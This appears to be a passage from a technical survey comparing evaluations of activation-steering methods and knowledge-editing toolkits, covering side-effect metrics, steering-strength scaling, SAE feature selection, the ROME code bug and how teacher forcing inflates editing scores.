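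A judge model can also give higher scores to text it wrote itself. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk in their tests by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training examples and steering prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to grade the results. Scores also depend on the judge, so GPT-4's scores in EasyEdit2 are not directly comparable with GPT-4o-mini's in AxBench, even though both use the same three categories.

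Tests with checkable answers, such as IFEval and multiple-choice exams, avoid most of these problems. But they don't measure qualities such as whether an essay sounds cheerful, so scoring the intended effect of steering usually requires a judge or classifier. Checkable tests are most useful for measuring what else the steering changed.

### Which side effects the toolkits measure

| Toolkit | Side effects measured by default |
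|---|---|
| AxBench | Relevance to the instruction and fluency |
| EasyEdit2 | Fluency in the published test; the LLM judge adds relevance |
| AI Steerability 360 | Whatever the use case lists, such as the reward score |
| SteeringSafety | Nine areas of safety, including bias and made-up facts |
| pyvene, repeng, Dialz, EasySteer | None |

With most of these toolkits, a steering vector could make a model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with crimes, and the standard scores would not change. The October 2026 suite by Yang and colleagues, called SteerScope, is an attempt to fill the gap. It has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answer expresses the concept, and eleven measure side effects:

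- relevance and fluency, with AxBench's scales
- language understanding (SuperGLUE), knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and obedience to checkable instructions (IFEval)
- truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two measures of social bias (BBQ)
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones (both from JailbreakBench)

The remaining three measure whether steering works in other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets. To test this dependence, which repeated trials cannot measure, Yang and colleagues train each method on five different samples of 24 examples.

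To compare side effects on different scales, they divide each loss by the range of its metric:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on its scale of 0 to 2 gives a d of 0.1, as does a fall in MMLU accuracy from 55% to 45%. For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven values.

### What SteerScope found

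Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR, which applies a learned vector at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token, scored higher than prompting on concept expression. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

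The result means only that no steering method beat prompting on both counts at once, so prompting may not be the best choice for every purpose. Someone who needs the concept to be as strong as possible might accept A-PSR's side effects, and a plain prompt has no setting for increasing the concept's strength.

The composite gives a loss of fluency the same weight as an equal normalised rise in compliance with harmful requests, but few users would. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in 99.9% of cases on the 9B model no method beat prompting on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure was 92% on the 9B model and 89% on the 2B model. A user who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

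The next table shows results for five methods on the 2B model, using the strength with the best overall score. The first three columns show changes on scales of 0 to 2 when the instructions are in English. The last column shows the share of the overall improvement that remains, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share kept in other languages |
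|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 66% |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 46% |

DiffMean loses more than half of its benefit in languages other than English. The concept appears almost as strongly as in English (0.309 against 0.314), but the loss of relevance grows from 0.265 to 0.606 and the loss of fluency from 0.260 to 0.578. AxBench cannot detect this because its ten instructions per concept are all in English. Ten of the 23 methods, including PCA, LAT, the linear probe and both SAE methods, improved the overall score by less than 0.1 in English, too little for a meaningful comparison between languages.

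The amount of training data can also change how methods compare. DiffMean and HyperSteer kept a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. AxBench gives every method 144 examples, which suits the methods that need more data.

Some vectors had the side effect of slightly raising the 2B model's MMLU accuracy at low strength. The gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. If any small disturbance could raise accuracy, the reversed vector should have raised it too, so the concept itself seems to have affected the model's ability to answer exam questions.

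Methods that did well on most metrics did not reliably avoid the side effect of false refusals, and sometimes did worse on it. A developer who picks a method by its composite score could end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless questions, so the individual scores are worth checking too.

SteerScope tests only two models, both from 2024 and from the same family. Methods that steer a single layer always use layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model, so differences between the two models may partly reflect relative depth. Yang and colleagues also choose each method's strength on the same English prompts that they use to report its results, whereas AxBench uses separate prompts for each. They acknowledge that this may make the results at the chosen strength look too good. Prompting has no strength to choose, so any such bias would favor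 steering, and the finding that steering still fails to beat prompting on both counts is, if anything, conservative.

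## Implementation choices that change steering results

Two papers can both report a steering strength of 20 and apply very different amounts of steering. The equation h' = h + αv does not specify the length of v, and adding the same vector has a smaller relative effect on a long activation than on a short one.

### What the strength is measured against

Suppose v has a norm (length) of 1 and α is 20. The added vector αv is then 50% as long as an activation with norm 40, but only 10% as long as one with norm 200. If v is perpendicular to both activations, adding αv rotates the first by about 27 degrees and the second by about 6.

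AI Steerability 360 takes a raw number for CAA, so the user has to know the typical norm at the chosen layer. AxBench instead multiplies a factor by the concept's maximal activation, which is the largest value of h·v for any token in a set of texts. If the maximum is 30 for one concept and 5 for another, a factor of 2 gives strengths of 60 and 10. For SAE features, AxBench takes the maximum from Neuronpedia. When Wu and colleagues computed it from their own texts, the average SAE score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

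Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, make the strength a fraction of each token's own norm:

h' = h + α‖h‖v

They test values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They explain that norms vary so much with depth and between model families that a fixed addition could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, set a target angle instead. They choose the cosine γ that the steered activation should have with v, and calculate the strength this requires:

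α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Here r is the activation's norm and c is its cosine with v before steering. If c is 0 and the target cosine is 0.5, an activation with a norm of 40 needs a strength of about 23, and one with a norm of 200 needs about 115. In a search for a single strength per model that would reach the target on average, Gemma needed a much wider range than the other models.

Scores from papers with different scales are hard to compare. On AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, CAA scores 0.48 in the tests by Xenos and colleagues, while the closely related DiffMean scores 0.322 in AxBench's own results at a neighbouring layer. Prompting scores about the same in both (1.03 and 1.075). The new scale may have raised CAA's score, but Xenos and colleagues also use only 50 concepts and a different judge, and they choose the strength without cross-validation, which tends to inflate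 steering scores.

They also decode greedily, always taking the most likely next token, whereas AxBench samples at a temperature of 1. According to Wu and colleagues, the decoding strategy can raise or lower a method's score, and many steering papers apply a penalty for repeated tokens. AxBench doesn't, because ordinary users rarely set one. Too much steering often causes repetition, so a penalty could make high steering strengths look safer than they are.

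### Choosing the strength

Researchers have to choose a steering factor, whatever scale they use. In AxBench, raising the factor lowered the relevance score for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones. The best factor therefore depends on the layer as well as the concept.

In AI Steerability 360's sweep of PASTA, too, results got worse above a strength of about 10 to 15. But Miehling and colleagues' first benchmark example fixes the strength at 5, so anyone who copies it without running the sweep is probably testing PASTA below its best setting.

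A search for each concept shows how well a method can do with careful tuning, but a company that deploys a steered chatbot is unlikely to retune it for every new kind of prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose one strength per method on calibration data and keep it fixed while testing the target behaviour, general abilities and resistance to stresses such as role prompts, translation and Base64-encoded text. All the questions are multiple choice. The table gives some of the accuracies before any stress is applied.

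| Method | Hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| CAA | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| PCA | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| ITI | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

CAA and ITI did very well on hallucination with Llama but had little or no effect with Qwen. PCA made Llama much less accurate than it was without steering. This may be because the vector pointed the wrong way, since PCA does not determine its sign.

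Stress tests that changed the prompt removed part of CAA's gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat. CAA had raised the model from 0.59 to 0.78 on hallucination, on the score that Ding and colleagues use for calibration. The steered score fell to 0.67 when they added a role prompt and to 0.72 when they reworded the template. Qwen's score did not fall, but CAA had raised it by only 0.06.

A steering strength that works on the first reply can fail later in a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first reply and kept them for 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. The share of CAA's replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10%. The concept still appeared in half the replies at the end, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck in repetition. For prompting, the combined share fell from 91% to 71%. For their own method, which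 removes directions shared with other concepts from the steering vector, it fell from 93% to 80%. With only five concepts and 30 conversations per method, the lead over prompting is uncertain, but CAA's drop is too large to be sampling error. A benchmark of single answers, such as AxBench, would not have shown this drop.

### Adding, clamping and normalising

With an SAE feature, the code can either add a fixed amount of the feature's direction or clamp the feature to a target value t:

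h' = h + (t − z)v

Here z is the feature's current value. If t is 100 and z is 30, clamping adds 70v. Additive steering at a strength of 100 would add 100v, even where the text already contained the concept.

AxBench's main results use addition, but Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, because most of Anthropic's work on SAE steering uses it. They tested a version of clamping that only raises the feature's value as well.

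| Operation | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Clamping upwards only | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Clamping roughly halved the average score, although the loss was small at layer 31 of the 9B model. This result may depend on how the code calculates z, the feature's activation. SAEs normally set weak features to zero, but the clamping formula in AxBench's appendix omits this step, so z could be negative, and clamping would then add more than the target value t. If the code follows the printed formula, other versions of clamping might do better.

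Normalising a steering vector, or scaling it to length 1, can change the effect of a given strength setting. AxBench normalises every learned steering vector except the supervised steering vector (SSV), which is trained directly to make answers containing the concept more likely. SSV had the lowest steering score, 0.026, even though it detected concepts well (AUC 0.912).

The missing normalisation may partly explain SSV's score of 0.026. AxBench multiplies its factor by the largest value of h·v, so doubling the length of v doubles both the strength and the vector, which makes the addition four times as long. In one sample from the paper, a factor of only 0.2 made SSV produce gibberish. But Wu and colleagues also found SSV hard to steer with when they normalised it, so the score does not measure the effect of normalisation alone.

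Some methods normalise the steered activation rather than the steering vector. Adding a vector at a right angle to an activation always increases the activation's norm, from 40 to about 44.7 in the first example. These methods scale it back to 40, on the theory that an activation's direction carries the concept and its norm should stay natural.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this theory on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Linear probes detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity almost as well when every activation was scaled to length 1, while probes given only the norm did little better than chance, suggesting that direction carries these concepts. But restoring the original norm after CAA added its steering vector made little difference to the target behaviour or to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

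The norm mattered more in a method that rotates every token's activation to the same angle. At a target cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation by a factor of 1.2 instead of preserving its norm reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The task score changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points, so a test that scored only sentiment, for example, would barely show the difference. A toolkit that always preserved the norm would make strong steering of this kind look more harmful than it needs to be.

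### Which tokens the code steers

The choice of tokens also affects how strong a given setting is. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much norms vary three quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Tokens measured | Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one in the prompt | 52.7% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
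| All in the prompt | 99.6% | 140.0% | 126.1% | 478.8% |
| Generated | 21.1% | 12.5% | 89.6% | 11.0% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token causes much of the variation in norm across the prompt. Its norm is far larger than those of the other tokens, probably because attention heads use it as a fallback. In Gemma, by contrast, norms vary a lot even at the last token of the prompt.

Suppose the first token's activation has a norm of 2,000 and the next 19 have norms of 40. Adding a steering vector of length 20 to every token barely changes the first one, but the vector is half as long as each of the other activations. Scaling the vector to half of each token's norm instead adds a vector of length 1,000 to the first token, and many attention heads then read from that token.

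The first token can also distort a steering strength based on the average token norm. The mean norm of these 20 tokens is 138, so setting α to half the mean gives 69, which is 173% of a typical token's norm. Excluding the first token from the mean gives the intended strength of 20.

The beginning-of-text token can affect the steering vector. A model computes the same activation for this token whatever follows, so the activation cancels when the code subtracts one average from the other, provided it has the same weight in both. If DiffMean averages over every token, and the positive texts have 100 tokens while the negative ones have 50, the activation has a weight of 1% in one average and 2% in the other. With a norm of 2,000, it leaves a remainder of length 20 that is unrelated to the concept. Skipping the first token avoids the problem.

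Norms vary much less among generated tokens in the instruction-tuned models. If the code steers only the answer, a raw strength therefore stays fairly even relative to the norm from token to token. The strength would still need adjusting for another layer or model.

### When a vector follows the letter of the answer

CAA usually learns its vector from multiple-choice questions, so the vector may contain the difference between two answer letters as well as the difference between two behaviours. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng et al., 2026) tested which of these the vector follows, using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected.

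The vectors came from questions in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. The test questions gave the letters different meanings, while the vector, layer and strength stayed fixed. If A now means expected, a vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" should make A more likely when its effect depends on meaning, but should still favour C when its effect depends on the letter.

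The table shows how far the vectors moved the models towards the original letter and towards the original meaning. Each score is the change in the log-probability difference between two answers, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length, averaged over four models.

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Towards the original letter | Towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
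| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vector had a large effect of 4.63 with the unchanged format, but with other formats its effect on meaning was much smaller and twice went in the wrong direction. A researcher who tested only the unchanged format could easily have concluded that the vector controlled the model's judgement of social norms.

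When Gao and colleagues replaced the labels A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, the vectors still favoured the label at the same place in the sequence, though less strongly. The order of the options on the page mattered less. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect on its own, while the rest produced 1.0%.

Reading the activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, reduced the effect on the original letters from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. Reading the activation a few dozen tokens earlier can therefore produce a very different vector from the same examples. That vector does not necessarily follow meaning, though, since removing the letter component did not strengthen the effect on meaning.

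On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed meaning more than letters in all five changed formats. Qwen's vectors also followed meaning more on a test of logical relations between sentences and on the larger NormBank test, which also varied the symbols and their order, but the other three models' vectors followed letters more on both. Shuffling the letters while building the vector, as SteeringSafety does, should make it depend less on them. Researchers can also shuffle the letters in the test to check whether this worked.

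Steering can also affect multiple-choice scores and written answers differently. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors on two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic. FaithSteer-BENCH's refusal results are all multiple choice, so they may not predict how often a steered chatbot would refuse a request.

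### The second evaluation of sparse autoencoders

AxBench's low score for SAE features, 0.165, led many readers to doubt that SAEs were useful for steering. Wu and colleagues themselves attributed at least part of the low score to Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature's description is wrong, the output is scored for a different concept from the one the feature promotes.

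In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen reported much better results from features they had chosen and labelled with human-made data. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but scored below prompting.

Their labels come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, the code calculates the share of tokens on which an SAE feature is active. It predicts a tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and compares the predictions with the real tags. The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score:

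F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. Jørgensen and Hansen use a calibrated version that multiplies FP by a weight. With their settings, a false alarm counts about 53 times as much as a miss if 5% of posts have the tag.

For example, in a set of 1,000 posts with 50 about baseball, one feature might correctly flag 40 of the 50 but also raise ten false alarms, while another flags only 25 and raises none. Ordinary F1 is higher for the first feature (0.80 against 0.67), but the calibrated score is much higher for the second (0.67 against 0.13). The stricter calibrated score suits these data because users often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly, which makes correct predictions look like false alarms. A feature scores better if it responds only to posts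 that say a lot about the topic.

The code then drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a poor output score, an existing estimate of how well a feature can steer text. It keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. One of the remaining features is labeled "alcohol". When a model steered with this feature was asked to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 1.5 out of 2.

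The improvement over AxBench could have many causes, because the two studies differ in more than their labels.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions | Stack Exchange tags that match a feature |
| Type of SAE | Less sparse | About 10 features active per token |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Operation | Addition | Clamping on every token, including the first |
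| Strengths tried | 14 factors | 20 target values, from 100 to 575 |
| Choice of strength | On five answers, scored on another five | Cross-validation on 20 answers |

Jørgensen and Hansen reran AxBench's baselines, testing SAE steering and prompting on 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia descriptions. The results largely agreed with AxBench's, so the new layers, clamping and more careful search for steering strength are unlikely to explain the improvement on their own.

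They next varied parts of their own method. Using less sparse SAEs made little difference, and removing the output score lowered performance only modestly. Even without the output score, features chosen by the new method steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions. Better labels cannot explain that result, so choosing better features must also have helped.

The new labels may also be easier for any method. Prompting improved too, possibly because the model understands "baseball" more readily than a typical Neuronpedia description, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". But on the concept score alone, SAE steering was far behind prompting with the old labels and nearly caught up with the new ones. Most of its remaining disadvantage in the overall score must therefore come from less fluent or less relevant answers.

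One difference that Jørgensen and Hansen emphasise is doubtful. They write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, while they chose one for each pair of feature and tag. According to the AxBench paper, however, Wu and colleagues chose the factor separately for every method and concept, and an appendix plots the distribution of the best factors. Even a shared factor would have produced different strengths, because AxBench multiplies it by each concept's maximal activation. One would have to check the released code to see which description fits the published scores. The answer probably matters little for the new result, since random features still scored badly in the rerun.

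AxBench had already tried to choose better features by searching for the one that best detected each concept in the training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. One likely reason Jørgensen and Hansen got a different result is that they could discard any tag without a good match, while AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list.

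This freedom also weakens the comparison with LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. If the tags are easier for LoRA too, as they were for prompting, LoRA would again score higher than SAE steering.

The result may not extend to other models, since the same method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with a different set of SAEs. On Gemma, the method was sensitive to its settings, especially the weight on false alarms and the minimum number of posts per tag. Jørgensen and Hansen guarded against overfitting by leaving layer 17 and four of the eleven forums out of the tuning, and steering still improved at layer 17.

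They also found answers that the judge seemed to have scored incorrectly. With the "spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher scores than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

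## Knowledge-editing toolkits and the scores their tests produced

The usual test for knowledge editing made methods look far better than they were. Six methods run through EasyEdit averaged about 96% on that test, but between 39% and 56% when researchers scored the same edits more strictly. Knowledge editing should still be easier to score than steering, because every edit has a known target answer, while scoring steering can require judging qualities such as how cheerful a response sounds.

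### From an edit request to a set of scores

An EasyEdit user starts with a request, which contains a prompt and a target. In one example from the documentation, the prompt is "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" and the edit changes the answer from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "University of Michigan". A settings file names the model and the weights to change. The user loads both into an `Editor` object and calls `edit()`.

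Behind that call, every method implements the same function, `apply_to_model`, which takes a request and returns the edited model. Switching methods therefore mostly means loading a different settings file, although for some methods the user must first train a helper network. The `sequential_edit` setting controls whether EasyEdit restores the original weights after each edit or lets the edits accumulate.

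EasyEdit then scores the result. Wang and colleagues use six metrics:

- reliability: accuracy on the edited prompt itself
- generalization: accuracy on rewordings of the prompt
- locality: how far the answers to unrelated questions stay the same
- portability: whether the model can use the new fact, for example in a further step of reasoning
- fluency: the entropy of word pairs and triples
- efficiency: time and GPU memory

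Locality is the share of output tokens that the edit leaves unchanged. In an example from EasyEdit's README, the model produces tokens 29, 234 and 334 before the edit and 29, 234 and 333 afterwards, for a score of 66.67. An edit could get this score even if it made a correct answer wrong, for example by changing the last digit of a year.

### Where the methods put a new fact

Wang and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Memory-based methods keep the new fact outside the original weights. GRACE stores replacement activations in a codebook, and IKE puts the fact in the prompt. WISE keeps a second copy of some weights for edited facts and routes each question to either the originals or the copy. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a helper network to turn an example into a weight update. Locate-then-edit methods, including ROME and MEMIT, look for the weights that store the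 fact, then change them. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once.

The editing methods differ a lot in speed. Ten edits to a seven-billion-parameter Llama model took 188 seconds with ROME and 6 seconds with MEND, not counting the time to train MEND's helper network.

### ROME's weight update

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. The MLP's first matrix helps turn the subject of a sentence, such as "Watts Humphrey", into a vector k, the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which carries what the model associates with the subject. To change the fact, ROME first finds a value v* that makes the model produce the new answer. It then replaces W with a matrix Ŵ that turns k into v* while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

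Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v* − Wk is the difference between ROME's target value and the value W gives now. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of many other texts, so C reflects which directions those keys use most. Multiplying k by the inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the update away from those directions. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the numerator is a column times a row. This product is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that Ŵk equals v*.

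As an example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If k is (1, 1) and v* is (3, 1), the gap is (2, 0) and the denominator is 2. The update is then the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as intended, and still leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The key (1, 0) partly overlaps with k, so its value changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

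### The mismatch in ROME's code

A single ROME edit could sometimes ruin a model, leaving it repeating one word. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found no cause in the mathematics but found a fault in the code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault.

ROME is supposed to use an average key, k̄, computed from several copies of the prompt with random text in front, so that the edit also works in other contexts. The official code used k̄ in some places and the key of the bare prompt, kᵘ, in others:

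update = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

This does little harm when the two keys are similar. When they point in very different directions, the denominator can approach zero and the update becomes enormous. In the small example, if k̄ is still (1, 1) but kᵘ is (1, −0.9), the denominator is 0.1 and the update has the rows (20, 20) and (19, 19). The new matrix still turns kᵘ into exactly (3, 1), so the edit would pass a test on the edited prompt, but the matrix also turns (1, 0) into (21, 19).

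In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that ruined the model. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. When k̄ was used throughout, the highest perplexity after an edit was 71.

In nearly all the destructive edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was the first token of the prompt. The first token's activations are unlike those of any other token, which also causes problems for steering strengths. Adding random text before the prompt moves the subject to a later position, which is why k̄ and kᵘ differed so much. Llama and Mistral models mostly avoided this collapse because every text they process starts with a special token, but they collapsed too when Yang and colleagues removed it.

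Gupta and colleagues call the corrected version R-ROME. They made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J with each version and then tested all the edits.

| Version | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Unrelated facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| R-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |

The sudden collapses disappeared with R-ROME, so the original code appears to have caused all of them. Slower damage still builds up over many edits. R-ROME scored 80.62 on unrelated facts when each edit was made to a fresh model, but 59.52 after 5,000 edits in a row, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines.

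On the cases that used to ruin GPT-2-XL, the corrected method left the model intact, but only 5% of the edits succeeded. Success rose to 100% when Yang and colleagues also put random text in front of the test question, which few real users would do.

By spring 2024, EasyEdit's README listed R-ROME next to the original ROME, so "ROME" scores that papers report from EasyEdit could come from either version. The developers fixed further bugs in ROME and MEMIT in November 2024. They also tell users to turn off 16-bit arithmetic to reproduce ROME's results on one of their benchmarks.

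### The first scores and the fine-tuning baseline

Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-2-7B with ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The table shows seven of them.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L (fine-tuning) | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |
| IKE (in-context) | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |
| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 |
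| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |

In-context editing, the simplest baseline, came first on three of the four metrics. It was weak on locality because a fact in the prompt can also influence answers to unrelated questions.

Wang and colleagues concluded that knowledge editing is more reliable than traditional fine-tuning and generalizes better, but this conclusion depended on the toolkit's fine-tuning baseline, FT-L. FT-L is an unusual form of fine-tuning that changes one MLP layer, limits how far each weight can move, and trains only on the prediction at the last token, even when the answer has several tokens. In March 2024, after a user's suggestion, the developers added FT-M, which trains on every token of the answer. In a later table in EasyEdit's README,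 also for ZsRE questions and Llama-2-7B, FT-L succeeds in 53.93% of edits, ROME in 96.77% and FT-M in 99.98%. FT-M also has much better locality than ROME (89.78 against 53.67).

EasyEdit also offers AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, and scores the unedited model for comparison.

### The same edits under a stricter test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked whether such scores would hold in ordinary use. They used EasyEdit to apply FT-M, MEND, R-ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE to three models, starting each edit from the original weights. They scored the edited models with both the usual editing test and a test modelled on standard question answering.

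QAEdit is a new dataset of 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", drawn from three existing collections. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, so a correct answer afterwards was very likely the result of the edit.

Average reliability fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. It fell nearly as much on the older datasets, so harder questions cannot explain most of the drop.

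To find the cause, Yang and colleagues divided the test into four parts and varied them separately on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row in the table of their results keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test | FT-M | R-ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
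| No teacher forcing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| LLM judge instead of token matching | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

The usual test repeats the exact prompt from the edit. Yang and colleagues' first change was to put "Please answer the question:" in front of it and mark the question and answer with "Q:" and "A:". Most methods lost five to seven points, but GRACE lost 59. Its generalization score of 0.43 in the original EasyEdit table was already a sign that it needs almost the exact prompt.

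The next change is to stop using teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for the token that the test records at position j:

ŷⱼ = argmax p(t | x, y*₁, …, y*ⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the question, p is the model's probability for each possible token t, and argmax picks the most likely token. The y* tokens come from the correct answer, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In normal generation, the model's earlier outputs ŷ₁ to ŷⱼ₋₁ replace the y* tokens.

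Suppose the question is where Watts Humphrey works, the target answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and each word is one token. The edit has failed, and the model would answer "Harvard University in Cambridge" on its own. With teacher forcing, the model first predicts "Harvard", which is wrong. The test then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model predicts "Institute". As the test supplies each further target word, the model predicts "of" and then "Technology". The failed edit scores 75% because three of the four tokens are right, whereas the model's own answer would score 0.

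Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer, helps real models even without an edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama-3 model 2,000 ZsRE questions and split them by whether its answers agreed with the dataset. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% where they agreed and 37.6% where they did not, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the answer.

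Token matching has a similar weakness. Even without teacher forcing, a model that keeps its old answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", matches three of the four target tokens. When Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer right or wrong, scores fell by another three to eleven points.

The last change is to where the answer ends. The usual test cuts it off at the length of the target, which nobody knows in real use. When Yang and colleagues let the model continue until it produced a full stop, a new line or an end-of-text token, it often went on too long. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In another case, a false statement immediately followed the right answer.

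The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as incorrect, so part of this last drop comes from models that learned the fact but kept repeating the answer. Such answers would annoy a user, but a program could clean up many of them. The 38.9% is a reasonable estimate of how often the edited models gave a usable answer, but it probably underestimates how often they learned the fact.

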